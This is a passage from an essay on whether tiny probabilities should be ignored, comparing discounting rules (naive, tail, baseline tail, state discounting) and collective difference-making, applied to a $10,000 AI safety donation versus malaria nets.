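With so many thresholds to choose from, people can easily pick one that gives the answer they want. Someone who finds AI safety far-fetched can adopt one in a million and dismiss the $10,000 gift, while someone who already gives to AI safety can adopt Monton's number and still count the gift. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists four key objections to treating small probabilities as zero, and two of them concern arbitrariness.

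Some adjustment of the threshold is reasonable, because nobody can derive one from first principles. We have to test candidates against cases where we are confident of the answer, as Monton did with his run of tails. But including the disputed case among the tests is a mistake. A donor can guard against it by writing down her threshold before she estimates what her gift would achieve.

She should then apply the same threshold to everything else she does. Lewis points out that someone who ignores chances below one in a million can't justify voting in an election with more than 10 million voters by the chance that her vote will decide it. Monton's threshold is low enough that someone who otherwise maximises expected value must prefer a 1 in a trillion chance of saving two trillion lives to saving one life for certain. If she can't accept her threshold's consequences elsewhere, she doesn't really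 hold it, and she shouldn't use it to argue for or against AI safety work.

People can also cheat by changing the estimate instead of the threshold. A researcher who discovers that her career falls just short of Condorcet's threshold may decide that her work is a little more effective than she had thought. This is harder to notice, because revising an estimate usually looks like ordinary care.

### Comparing the wrong probability

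Another mistake is to compare the threshold with the baseline risk instead of with the difference a contribution makes to that risk. A 10% risk of catastrophe is a thousand times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but the $10,000 gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

Critics of AI safety can make the reverse mistake. Buffon's threshold was for the probability that a man would die that day, and the FDA's was for the probability that a consumer would get cancer. Both are probabilities that something bad happens at all. A critic who takes a threshold that seemed reasonable for such probabilities and applies it to the tiny change that one donor makes needs a separate argument that it is also right for changes. Condorcet's threshold was already a difference in probability, but it was a difference between two men's risks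 that neither man could change.

Relative reductions cause similar confusion. The $10,000 gift removes one ten-millionth of the baseline risk. If that risk is 10%, her chance of making the difference is 1 in 100 million, a fifth of what a threshold of 1 in 20 million requires. The gift appears to meet the threshold if the relative reduction is mistaken for her chance.

### Reading precision into guesses

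A career with about a 1 in 170,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe falls below Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768. If the career were worth $7 million instead of $6 million, its chance would exceed the threshold. No one can estimate the value of a career that closely, and the 1% and 10% used in the calculation are much rougher estimates.

A reader of *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* objected that we have good records for aircraft engines, one of Lewis's examples, but that an estimate of what a year of AI safety research achieves might multiply five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five are off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 100,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical error is a factor of about 170. That is still larger than the gap between Condorcet's threshold and either one in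 a million or Buffon's threshold.

Another reader suggested that a tiny probability is troubling only when we have more or less made it up. On this view, if good astronomical data showed that a new telescope had a 1 in a trillion chance of averting extinction, we should act on that number. Lewis agreed that poor evidence matters, but preferred to account for it in the estimate itself. In Lewis's view, someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish should lower the estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then take the result at face value.

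This seems right for a person who already uses probabilities, because the alternative counts the same doubt twice. Suppose the donor is 90% confident in the models that give her gift a 1 in a billion chance, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a model giving 1 in a million is correct. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000,000, or about 1 in 10 million. She should compare that single figure with her threshold. The gift doesn't pass just because one model gives it a 1 in a million chance. But she shouldn't ignore that model because it is probably wrong, since it contributes nearly all of her overall probability.

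She can also check how her estimate changes under criticism. One of Lewis's readers described debates in which a speaker claims that a disaster is 1% likely, a minute of argument reduces this to 0.1%, and another minute reduces it to 0.01%. If the opponent has five more equally good arguments but no time to present them, the sensible estimate is well below 0.01%.

Sometimes it may be better not to rely on a number. The FAA requires probability calculations for many aircraft systems, but it excludes the equipment that passengers use in an emergency evacuation. Evacuations happen in so many different ways that the FAA considers the probabilities impossible to determine, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A donor could similarly ask whether a project has a clear plan, competent staff and results that other people can check. The answers would help her choose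 between AI safety projects, but she still wouldn't know whether her chance of preventing a catastrophe is above one in a million.

The $10,000 donor can ignore most of this uncertainty. Her estimates differ by a factor of 700, but all of them are above Monton's threshold and below Condorcet's, Buffon's and the one-in-a-million threshold. A better estimate probably wouldn't change her answer under any of these. The researcher's estimates fall on both sides of Condorcet's threshold and of one in a million. If she uses either threshold, she has good reason to find out more about the size of the field and who would take the job if she didn't.

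## Choosing what to ignore: outcomes, extremes or differences

Whether the $10,000 gift counts depends on both the donor's threshold, here one in a million, and what she applies it to. With a 10% baseline risk, her gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, which equals an expected 80 lives saved among people now alive. The table shows how many of those 80 lives still count under five ways of applying the threshold.

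| What she ignores | Rule | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely outcomes, with any catastrophe this century as one outcome | Naive discounting | 80 lives |
| Unlikely outcomes, with a separate outcome for each hour | Naive discounting | 0 |
| The very best and very worst futures | Tail discounting | 80 lives |
| The largest gains and losses her gift could bring | Baseline tail discounting | 0 |
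| Unlikely states of the world, such as the one her gift decides | State discounting | 0 |

The malaria nets are worth two lives under all five rules, so she should give to AI safety under two of them and buy nets under the other three.

### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

Naive discounting is the simplest version of the idea. The donor drops every outcome whose own probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then calculates the expected value.

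Suppose she lists two outcomes, a catastrophe this century (10%) and no catastrophe (90%). Her gift changes these to 9.999999% and 90.000001%. All four probabilities are far above the threshold of one in a million, so she drops nothing and the gift keeps its full value. She never compares her 1 in 100 million with the threshold because it is the difference between two probabilities, not the probability of an outcome.

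But the donor could have written a longer list of outcomes. In Kosonen's example, extinction by an asteroid between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 is one outcome, and extinction in the following hour is another. If we spread a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe evenly over the 876,600 hours in a century, each hour has about a 1 in 8.8 million chance, and a donor with a one-in-a-million threshold ignores them all. With Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, she would ignore every hour even if a catastrophe were certain to happen at some point in the century.

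Nobody should ignore a certain catastrophe because its timing is uncertain, but it is hard to find a principle that rules out the longer list. The most natural one, treating two outcomes as different only if we prefer one to the other, doesn't rule it out. Most people would prefer extinction on 16 February to extinction on 15 February because it gives everyone one more day, so the principle lists the two dates separately. Kosonen calls it absurd to divide outcomes this way before discounting. She also describes a dart that could land on any point of a board, where each point brings a different prize. Every exact point has a probability of zero, so even the lowest threshold would make us ignore every prize.

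Naive discounting also produces sudden jumps. Suppose the baseline risk and the donor's threshold are both exactly 0.1%, so she still counts the catastrophe if she does nothing. A gift that lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion pushes it just below the threshold, and she then treats the whole 0.1% as gone. She calculates that the gift saves 8 million lives in expectation, when it saves 0.8.

### Using small chances only to break ties

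Suppose a donor can press a button that has a one in a billion chance of saving a life and no downside. If the donor uses naive discounting with a one-in-a-million threshold, they have no reason to press it. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some.

Lexical discounting avoids this mistake. The donor first compares her options without the improbable outcomes. She considers those outcomes only if the options are otherwise equal, so she presses the button. The rule doesn't help a small gift that has already lost its value through discounting, because the nets save two lives and there is no tie to break.

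Kosonen shows that lexical discounting can still lead to a violation of statewise dominance. Imagine 100 lottery tickets, one of which will be drawn. In lottery A, 50 tickets pay $10, one pays $100 and 49 pay nothing. Lottery B is the same except that one of the $10 tickets now pays $100. B is clearly better. But with an artificially high threshold of 3%, we drop the $100 prize from both lotteries and get

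A: 0.50 ÷ 0.99 × $10 = $5.05

B: 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × $10 = $5.00.

A ranks higher, so there is no tie and the $100 prizes are not considered. Improving a ticket has made the lottery rank lower, because the improved ticket no longer has a prize that counts.

### Ignoring the best and worst futures

Tail discounting gets the lotteries right. We arrange an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and remove probability equal to the threshold from each end. With a 3% threshold, we remove three losing tickets from the bottom of each lottery. From the top, we remove the $100 ticket and two $10 tickets from A, and two $100 tickets and one $10 ticket from B. Each lottery keeps 46 losing tickets and 48 that pay $10, so both have an expected value of $5.11. If we break the tie by comparing the full lotteries, B wins.

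To apply this to the gift, we can picture 100 million equally likely futures lined up from worst to best. The worst are perhaps worlds of enormous and lasting suffering. Further along are 10 million futures in which AI causes human extinction, followed by futures that go better. In the best, people may have settled other planets. A one-in-a-million threshold removes 100 futures from each end. The donor's gift moves one future from the extinction group to a better place in the line. Unless that future lands among the best 100, the move still counts, and the gift is still worth about 80 lives.

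Dividing the catastrophe by the hour makes no difference here, because the futures stay in the same order however finely we describe them.

Tail discounting can even preserve an extinction risk that is below the threshold. Suppose someone thinks extinction has only a 1 in 10 million chance, which is ten futures in the row. If nothing could be worse than extinction, those ten would be at the far left and the rule would remove them. If at least 100 futures are worse, the rule keeps them. Kosonen thinks both better and worse futures are likely enough for the rule to keep extinction. The world may contain more suffering than happiness, especially if we count animals, and may stay that way. It may also improve a great deal as technology advances.

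A donor to AI safety rarely needs this argument. Even if extinction were the worst possible outcome, a one-in-a-million threshold would remove only a small part of its probability, whether the baseline risk is 10% or the cautious 0.1%.

### The objection that tail discounting keeps too much

This result may not satisfy someone who wants to ignore remote possibilities. Tail discounting keeps a 1 in 10 million risk in the calculation because something worse is more likely, and that reason has little to do with why people wanted to ignore small probabilities.

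Tail discounting may not even protect Pascal from the mugger. Suppose Pascal thinks he has a 1% chance of going to heaven, where he would enjoy at least as many happy days as the mugger promises. The mugger's reward is then no longer among the most extreme one-millionth of Pascal's possible futures, so he has to count it, and the offer is again worth about 100 happy days. Someone who adopts tail discounting because the AI safety gift still counts under it may therefore have to pay muggers too, depending on what else they believe.

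Kosonen describes a variant, baseline tail discounting, that avoids this. We compare each future with what would have happened if the person had done nothing, instead of ranking the futures by how good they are. We then rank the differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain and remove both ends.

For the AI safety gift, this gives 99,999,999 zeros followed by a single gain of 8 billion lives. Removing 100 entries from the right removes that gain, so the gift is worth nothing. For the nets, every entry is a gain of two lives, so removing some from each end still leaves a gain of two lives. Pascal keeps his wallet too, whatever he believes about heaven, because the mugger's offer almost never changes what happens to him.

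This variant also reduces the value of contributions above the threshold. A researcher with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe has 1,000 large gains in her row of 100 million. Condorcet's threshold removes about 691 of them and leaves 309, so her career is worth about 25,000 lives instead of 80,000. As her chance rises above the threshold, the value of her work grows gradually from zero instead of jumping, as it does under naive discounting.

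The rule also treats possible harm more sensibly. The earlier gift had 7 chances in 100 million of preventing a catastrophe and 6 in 100 million of causing one, so it is worth 80 lives in expectation. With a threshold of 6.5 in 100 million, naive discounting of each chance values it at 560 lives. Baseline tail discounting removes all of the harm and most of the benefit, leaving a 0.5 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is worth 40 lives, which is too low but much closer to 80.

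### How many future people the case needs

Ordinary tail discounting keeps the catastrophe but removes the best futures, which longtermists may need for their argument. Kosonen considers a critic who says that the future looks enormous only because of unlikely scenarios, such as people settling space or creating digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). The critic concludes that if we ignore these scenarios, too few future people remain for longtermism to be true. Kosonen calls this the Small Future Argument.

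To test it, she uses her calculation that the gift to AI safety beats the nets, at 2.5 lives, if the expected number of people in the far future is above 25 billion. She starts the far future 100 years from now, and assumes that 11 billion people are alive at any time and that each lives for 80 years. It would take

25 billion ÷ 11 billion × 80 years = 182 years

for that many people to live.

The 182 years are the expected length of the far future alone, not counting the next century. If humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year, it needs an expected lifespan of 265 years from today to reach that figure. It then has a 68.5% chance of surviving the next century, after which it can expect another 265 years, and 68.5% of 265 is 182. The corresponding extinction risk is about 0.38% a year, or a little under a third per century.

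| Cause | Chance that $10,000 prevents extinction or a similar catastrophe | Future people needed | Expected lifespan needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

Kosonen cites an estimate that humanity would last at least 87,000 years if it faced only natural risks, and notes that related species have lasted about a million years on average. AI safety needs a far shorter future than either. Pandemic prevention needs more than 87,000 years but less than a million, and asteroid detection needs more than a million. The Small Future Argument therefore has some force against other longtermist causes, even if it fails against AI safety.

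The first 2,000 years contribute 264 of the 265 years. With a yearly risk of 0.38%, humanity has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting that long, so the total would barely change if a discounter ignored the small chance of surviving for an extremely long time.

A pessimist could still reject the result. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving each century, it could expect about 145 more years and 10 billion people in the far future. The gift would then be worth one future life, while the nets would be worth 2.5. But someone that pessimistic would probably also put the risk from AI above 0.1%. If the risk is 10%, the gift is a hundred times more likely to work, and it would match the nets with only 250 million future people.

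### Whether the case depends on settling space

Kosonen's conclusion relies on her estimate of what the money achieves. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from a much lower estimate. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which provides about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk, for instance through research on pandemics.

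To find a lower limit for what the second grant achieves, Tarsney supposes that everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for 1,000 years. He thinks they could surely raise humanity's chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys 20,000 of the 10<sup>16</sup> hours people would work in that time, so its proportional share of the increase adds 1 in 50 trillion to the chance of survival.

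He then asks how long the benefit would last. Something may later cancel it, such as another catastrophe that destroys humanity after all. If humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place, which would also limit how much the grant achieved. Let *r* be the yearly chance of such an event, *p* the chance that the grant makes the difference, and *v* the value of civilisation per year. If humanity stays on Earth at about its present size, the expected value of the grant is roughly

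*p* × *v* ÷ *r*.

Tarsney sets *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, which is 600,000 times what the public health grant provides. With *p* at 1 in 50 trillion, the grant for reducing existential risk is better only if *r* is below about 1 in 83 million per year. He considers this condition extremely demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves might be higher.

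In his other model, people start settling the stars 1,000 years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and each star supports 300 million people on average. In this model, the grant is better if *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 per year, which Tarsney finds plausible but not obvious.

Uncertainty between such scenarios favours the grant because the least likely scenario accounts for nearly all of the expected value, which should worry anyone who ignores small probabilities. Tarsney discusses the possibility that future people surround stars with computers running simulated minds, and that this might support 10<sup>25</sup> happy lives per star. Someone who gives this one chance in a trillion still expects 10 trillion lives per star from it, compared with 300 million in the more modest scenario. Tarsney concludes that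 the longtermist case looks robust for people who accept tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but that for others it may depend on plausible but debatable empirical claims.

Most of the disagreement with Kosonen comes from *p*. Scaled up to $1 million, her estimate for AI safety is 1 in 100 million, or 500,000 times Tarsney's figure, which he calls almost certainly far too pessimistic. With her estimate in the model and no space settlement, the grant wins when *r* is below 0.6% a year, assuming humanity survives the 1,000 years before Tarsney's far future begins. If the same yearly risk also applies during the 900 years after this century, the limit falls to about 0.15% a year, or 14% a century. That is slightly below the 1 in 6 that Ord gives for this century, so a longtermist who expects such a high risk to continue would need to assume space settlement or a more optimistic estimate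 of what the money does, unless they also count what happens in the centuries before the far future begins.

### Ignoring the state in which the gift decides

The objection most people have in mind is that one donor will almost certainly make no difference. State discounting expresses this objection, unlike naive and tail discounting. A state is a way the world might be, and it determines the outcome of each option. The donor ignores every state whose probability is below the threshold and compares her options in the remaining states.

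Kosonen divides the world into three states, using her conservative figures.

| | Catastrophe regardless | The gift decides | Safety regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| Give $10,000 to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The two options differ only in the middle column. If the donor's threshold is above 1 in 10 billion, she ignores that column, and giving to AI safety is then equivalent to doing nothing. The nets save two lives in every state, so she should buy them. Even if the baseline risk is 10%, of the thresholds proposed by Buffon, Condorcet and Monton, only Monton's is low enough for her to keep the column.

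Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she says it is the strongest of the three arguments she considers, which also include the Low Risks and Small Future Arguments. According to the No Difference Argument, the donor has no reason to give even if the risk is high and the future is vast.

### How to divide the states

The argument depends on dividing the world into those three states. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and we could give each its own state, just as we could give each hour its own outcome. Kosonen again considers dividing by value, which puts two situations in the same state only if each option turns out equally well in both.

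This can lead someone to ignore a very large chance of making a difference. Suppose the head of an international programme has an even chance of preventing a catastrophe that could take a million equally likely forms, each a little better or worse than the others. Each state in which the programme prevents the catastrophe then has a probability of 1 in 2 million. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the head ignores all these states and concludes that the work is pointless.

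A defender of the No Difference Argument could insist on the three-state table, since the question is whether the gift makes a difference. The defender would then have to specify which difference matters, because almost any gift makes some difference. A $10,000 donation pays part of someone's salary and changes what they do that month, so the state in which it changes something is nearly certain. Kosonen finds it arbitrary to choose whether an AI catastrophe occurs, whatever its form and however much is at stake. The choice seems less arbitrary for extinction, which either happens or doesn't, than for a catastrophe that might kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it.

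### Two space programmes

Dividing states by value also violates statewise dominance, which Kosonen illustrates with two space programmes. In the example, humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and either programme might extend this by settling other planets. Their costs are small and equal, so we can ignore them. The results depend on which of four events happens.

| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 | Do nothing |
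|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years | 1 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years | 1 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years | 1 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is better if B happens and otherwise the two are equal, so nobody should prefer Programme 2.

Now suppose that we use a threshold just above 2%, again unrealistically high, and compare each programme separately with doing nothing. For Programme 1, events B and C lead to the same result and form one state with a probability of 2%. We ignore it and scale up the rest:

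(0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.98 = 1.03 billion years.

For Programme 2, events A and B lead to the same result and form a state with a probability of 4%, which we keep. Only C, at 1%, drops out:

(0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.99 = 1.04 billion years.

We end up choosing Programme 2, although it is never better than Programme 1 and sometimes worse. We count Event B in favour of Programme 2 but ignore it when we assess Programme 1, where it would bring three billion more years. A lower threshold doesn't remove the problem, because we can make A, B and C correspondingly less likely.

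We could first discard any option that another option dominates, then apply state discounting to those that remain. Kosonen thinks this looks ad hoc, but allows that some people may accept the extra complication to get more intuitive answers. The donor would still buy nets rather than give to AI safety, because neither option dominates the other. The AI safety gift does better in the state where it makes the difference, and the nets do better in every other state.

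### Comparing the options with each other

The trouble with the space programmes arises because we compare each of them with doing nothing. We could instead compare the options with each other, two at a time, but the resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the threshold is 2%, and a donor with unusual influence has three options.

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Lives saved for certain |
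|---|---|---|
| Pure AI safety project | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed project | 4% | 1 |
| Malaria nets | 5% | 2 |

She prefers the pure project to the nets, because the state in which this choice decides the outcome has a probability of 2%, and she ignores only states less probable than that. She prefers the nets to the mixed project, because the state in which that choice decides the outcome has a probability of 1%, so she ignores it. In the remaining states, the nets save two lives and the mixed project saves one. For the same reason, she prefers the mixed project to the pure project, which saves no lives in the remaining states. So whichever of the three she chooses, she prefers one of the others.

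She can avoid the circle by comparing all three options at once. The 2% chance that the pure project does better than the nets then splits into two states of 1% each, because the mixed project prevents the catastrophe in only one of them. Both states are below the threshold, so she ignores them and buys nets. Without the mixed project, she would have chosen the pure one, so learning about a second way to reduce the risk leads her to do nothing to reduce it.

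These problems make state discounting hard to accept as a general rule for making choices. They don't show that one person's tiny chance deserves any weight, and Kosonen grants that someone might find a better way to divide states or to express the No Difference Argument. Her main reply to that argument concerns what happens when many people each ignore their own small chance of preventing the same catastrophe, and it doesn't rely on these problems.

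## Counting one person's chance or the whole group's

Under state discounting, the $10,000 gift is worth nothing when judged on its own, because the donor ignores the one improbable state in which it prevents a catastrophe. But many people give to AI safety, and some give every year. Their small chances of preventing a catastrophe may add up to a large one, so the donor might reach a different verdict if she judged the gift together with her other gifts, or with everyone else's.

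### Seat belts and repeated risks

Greaves and MacAskill compare work on existential risk with everyday safety. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They argue that society can affect the far future with a much higher probability than that. They are less sure about individuals, because few everyday precautions rely on a chance as small as 1 in 10 billion. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive. If seat belts prevent a third of deaths, wearing one on that drive has about a 1 in 1.5 billion chance of saving the driver's life.

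*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so it is more like picking up a free lottery ticket than giving away a large sum. It also objects to measuring the risk by distance, because someone who ignores risks of one in a billion and judges each mile separately would drive 500 miles without a belt, even if she would have worn one when judging the whole journey. According to the post, wearing a seat belt is sensible because the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100.

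Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying in a crash, at the rate Greaves and MacAskill use. That is a tenth of the post's figure but still high enough for the argument. If a seat belt removes a third of that risk, wearing one for life has a 1 in 3,000 chance of saving the driver. The cumulative chance passes one in a million after 1,500 miles and Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 after 15 years.

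Monton and Smith both accept this way of counting for a single person. As Kosonen explains their view, someone who faces relevantly similar choices should judge them together, and shouldn't ignore an outcome if its total probability across those choices is above the threshold. They assume that a rational person can commit to future choices. A driver who couldn't might wear her seat belt today because the total chance that it saves her over a lifetime is above the threshold, but later stop wearing it and never reach that total.

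The rule helps some donors. With a 10% baseline risk, one $10,000 gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe in the conservative model, and forty yearly gifts have a 1 in 2.5 million chance. Both are below the threshold of one in a million. But if each gift has the more optimistic 1 in 14 million chance, forty of them have about a 1 in 350,000 chance, which is above the threshold. The rule also prevents an absurd result for the donor with $10 million. Her money has a 1 in 100,000 chance if she gives it all at once, and it shouldn't become worthless because she splits it into a thousand gifts.

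Deciding which choices are similar enough to combine is harder. A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* imagined someone who will travel 250 miles by car and 250 by bicycle, with each risk just below the threshold. Treating the two separately seems arbitrary, since the same person could separate main roads from side roads. The post's author suggested grouping all decisions that might kill you, and accepted that someone who will only ever drive one mile may have no good reason to wear a seat belt.

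The more choices we group, the less often a threshold excludes anything. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao also groups choices, but to defend expected value, and argues that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering a larger series of decisions, would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

Another reader of the post explained seat belts differently. A driver who talks herself out of wearing one today could use the same reasoning tomorrow, so she should consider how today's decision affects her later ones. That explanation doesn't extend easily to a group, because a typical person has hardly any influence over what the rest of humanity does about existential risk.

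The author replied that someone who judges each mile separately will never wear a seat belt, even if her decisions don't influence each other. The author thinks it shouldn't matter whether one person gives a million dollars at once, gives it ten dollars at a time, or gives the last ten dollars after 99,999 other people have given ten each. The total is the same in all three cases, but in the third the donor controls only ten dollars of it, and critics of group reasoning consider this decisive.

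### A million defence systems

Kosonen moves from one person to many with a story about an asteroid that will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one has a small cost. Suppose there are a million systems with different operators, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid. If all the operators try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

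1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> = about 63%.

Now suppose that every operator uses state discounting with a threshold of 1 in 500,000. An operator's attempt decides the result only if it succeeds and no other attempt does. The chance of that is 1 in a million if nobody else tries, and about 1 in 2.7 million if everybody does. Both chances are below the threshold, so every operator ignores them, considers only the small downside of trying, and does nothing, and the asteroid hits.

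Kosonen calls this an each-we dilemma, a term from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Each person does better by the theory's standard, but the group does worse by it. In a prisoner's dilemma, people get a bad result because each looks after their own interests, whereas the operators here may all be perfectly altruistic and agree about everything, including the theory.

Naive discounting, which ignores improbable outcomes rather than improbable states, faces a similar problem. In Kosonen's version for this rule, many asteroids each have a tiny chance of hitting Earth, and each defence system can target only one. If there are a million asteroids, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance, at least one will hit with 63% probability. But the asteroid each operator could stop has only a one-in-a-million chance of hitting, so an operator who follows the rule ignores it.

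### Voting

Elections raise the same problem. People sometimes argue that nobody can justify voting by its consequences, because one vote almost certainly won't change the result. Parfit answered that even a small chance of changing the result can have a large expected benefit when the outcome affects millions of people.

Lewis's rule of thumb puts the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election with 100 million voters between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. If the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in total, a vote for that candidate has an expected benefit of $300 to $3,000, a good return on the hour it takes to vote.

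As Lewis points out, someone who ignores chances below one in a million can't use this argument. If all the better candidate's supporters ignore their own small chances and have no other reason to vote, such as duty or a wish to express support, they stay at home and the worse candidate wins. Someone who ignores such small chances but thinks these supporters should vote to get the better candidate elected has to consider what their votes do together.

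At a 10% baseline risk, the donor's 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe is at the bottom of the range for a voter in this election. But she gives up far more than an hour, so even if she accepts from the comparison with voting that her small chance counts, she still has to show that the gift does more good than the nets.

### Kosonen's two-sided argument

Kosonen says that people who discount tiny probabilities must accept collective difference-making to avoid each-we dilemmas. Under this principle, we should consider other people's choices and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She describes two ways to interpret the principle.

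The first is to choose a threshold low enough that no dilemma arises, and lower it further if one does. The asteroid operators would need a threshold below 1 in 2.7 million. But no fixed threshold is low enough for every possible case, since we can always imagine more systems that each have a smaller chance.

The second interpretation extends Monton's and Smith's rule from one person's choices to everyone's. Each operator reasons as if a single person faced all million choices one after another. That person would compare the 63% chance with the threshold and use every system.

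Kosonen then argues that the No Difference Argument fails against AI safety whether or not collective difference-making is right. If it is right, the donor should count her chance, because she and the others together have a high enough chance of preventing a catastrophe. If it is wrong, probability discounting leads to each-we dilemmas, which makes discounting implausible.

The first half depends on how large the group's chance is. Kosonen cautiously estimates that spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. That is above Condorcet's threshold and above one in a million, but below Buffon's threshold. If the baseline risk is 10% instead of 0.1%, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, which is above all three. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an extreme sceptic who gives $1 billion only a 1 in 10 billion chance, so even the whole group's chance falls below every proposed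 threshold except Monton's. Kosonen accepts that we may be unable to affect some existential risks even together.

### Whether a defender can accept the dilemmas

The second half of the argument fails if a defender of discounting can accept each-we dilemmas. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to do so in reply to a reader's example. In the example, everyone on Earth must choose between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million chance of a terribly painful experience. All 8 billion people have a threshold slightly above one in a million, so they all take the risk, and about 8,000 of them suffer. Everyone agrees that this is worse than 8 billion inconveniences.

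The author wanted to say that everyone had acted rationally and the 8,000 were just unlucky, but was much more inclined to add the chances together if each person could accept the inconvenience to protect somebody else. The reader found it strange to treat another person's risk differently from one's own. Even if the distinction is sound, it doesn't help a critic of AI safety, because a catastrophe would affect everyone, not only the people who declined to prevent it.

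Adding up chances across the people affected differs from adding them up across the people who act. Kosonen illustrates the first with someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person, but it will probably hit someone. If each person ignores their own risk, the shot seems better for everybody, since they all enjoy a few seconds of excitement. The shooter can see that this is wrong by considering the total risk from one bullet, whatever other shooters do. A discounter could therefore condemn the shot and still reject collective difference-making.

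Such a discounter would say that an operator in the asteroid story controls one system, not a million, and that the bad result comes from a pattern of choices no single operator could change. Other views that people accept also lead to each-we dilemmas. Suppose each of two parents can either save their own child from a small injury or save the other parent's child from a larger one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the larger injury. Most people wouldn't conclude that parents should stop caring more about their own children.

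The comparison isn't perfect, because the two parents want different things while the operators all want the same thing, and it is worse for a theory to defeat an aim that everyone shares. Still, a defender can hold that individuals should consider their own chances, while a government that can order all the operators to act should consider the total. This position is consistent, and it implies that a national AI safety programme could be worthwhile even though no private gift was. It also implies that the donor should welcome a law making 100,000 people give $10,000 each to AI safety, but see no reason to give unless the law forced her. Kosonen's argument shows that discounting has this consequence, but someone who finds Pascal's mugging worse may be willing to accept it.

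### A million people and the same mugger

Kosonen explains why collective difference-making doesn't also tell people to pay Pascal's mugger. The mugger either has magic powers or he doesn't, so the people who pay him succeed or fail together, and their small chances don't add up. If the chance that he is honest is 1 in 10 quadrillion, a million people who pay him still have only about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he rewards any of them.

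By contrast, if a million unrelated muggers each had an independent chance of being honest, the chance that at least one was honest would be about 1 in 10 billion. Reaching even one in a million would take about 10 billion muggers, more than the number of people alive.

Many cases fall between the independent defence systems and the single mugger. Suppose all the defence systems use the same guidance software, which may not work at all. In each row of the table, a single system has the same one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid.

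| Chance that the software works | Chance that one system succeeds if it does | Chance that a million systems succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | Certain | 1 in 1 million |

The group's chance can't exceed the chance that the software works. In the last row, the first system does everything a million could, just as the first person to pay the mugger learns whether he is honest. An operator can't tell from her own chance alone which row she is in.

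### What AI safety donors share

AI safety donors also all depend on the same conditions. Advanced AI has to be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe without further safety work, but not so hard to control that no research could help. Companies must also be willing to use the results. Doubling the number of donors doesn't make these conditions more likely, except where the money goes to persuading companies or governments.

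The formula for problems of unknown difficulty already separates the shared part from the part that adds up. It used a 10% chance that the work decides the outcome, which is the same for every donor and limits what they can all achieve. Within that limit, each gift adds to the chance that the field does enough work. If other people spend $1 billion and 100,000 donors add $10,000 each, the total doubles. With the range of difficulty used earlier, that gives a 5% chance of completing the work, so the donors' chance of preventing a catastrophe is

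10% × 5% = 1 in 200.

The average donor has a 1 in 20 million chance, and 100,000 of those chances add up to 1 in 200. The chances aren't independent, since they all depend on the same 10%, but they add up because each gift completes the work in a different set of futures. One gift does so if the required amount falls within one $10,000 range, and the next does so if it falls within the next range. Kosonen requires the chances to be sufficiently independent, but the relevant condition here is that different gifts can make the difference in different circumstances, whereas the people who pay the mugger all rely on the same circumstance.

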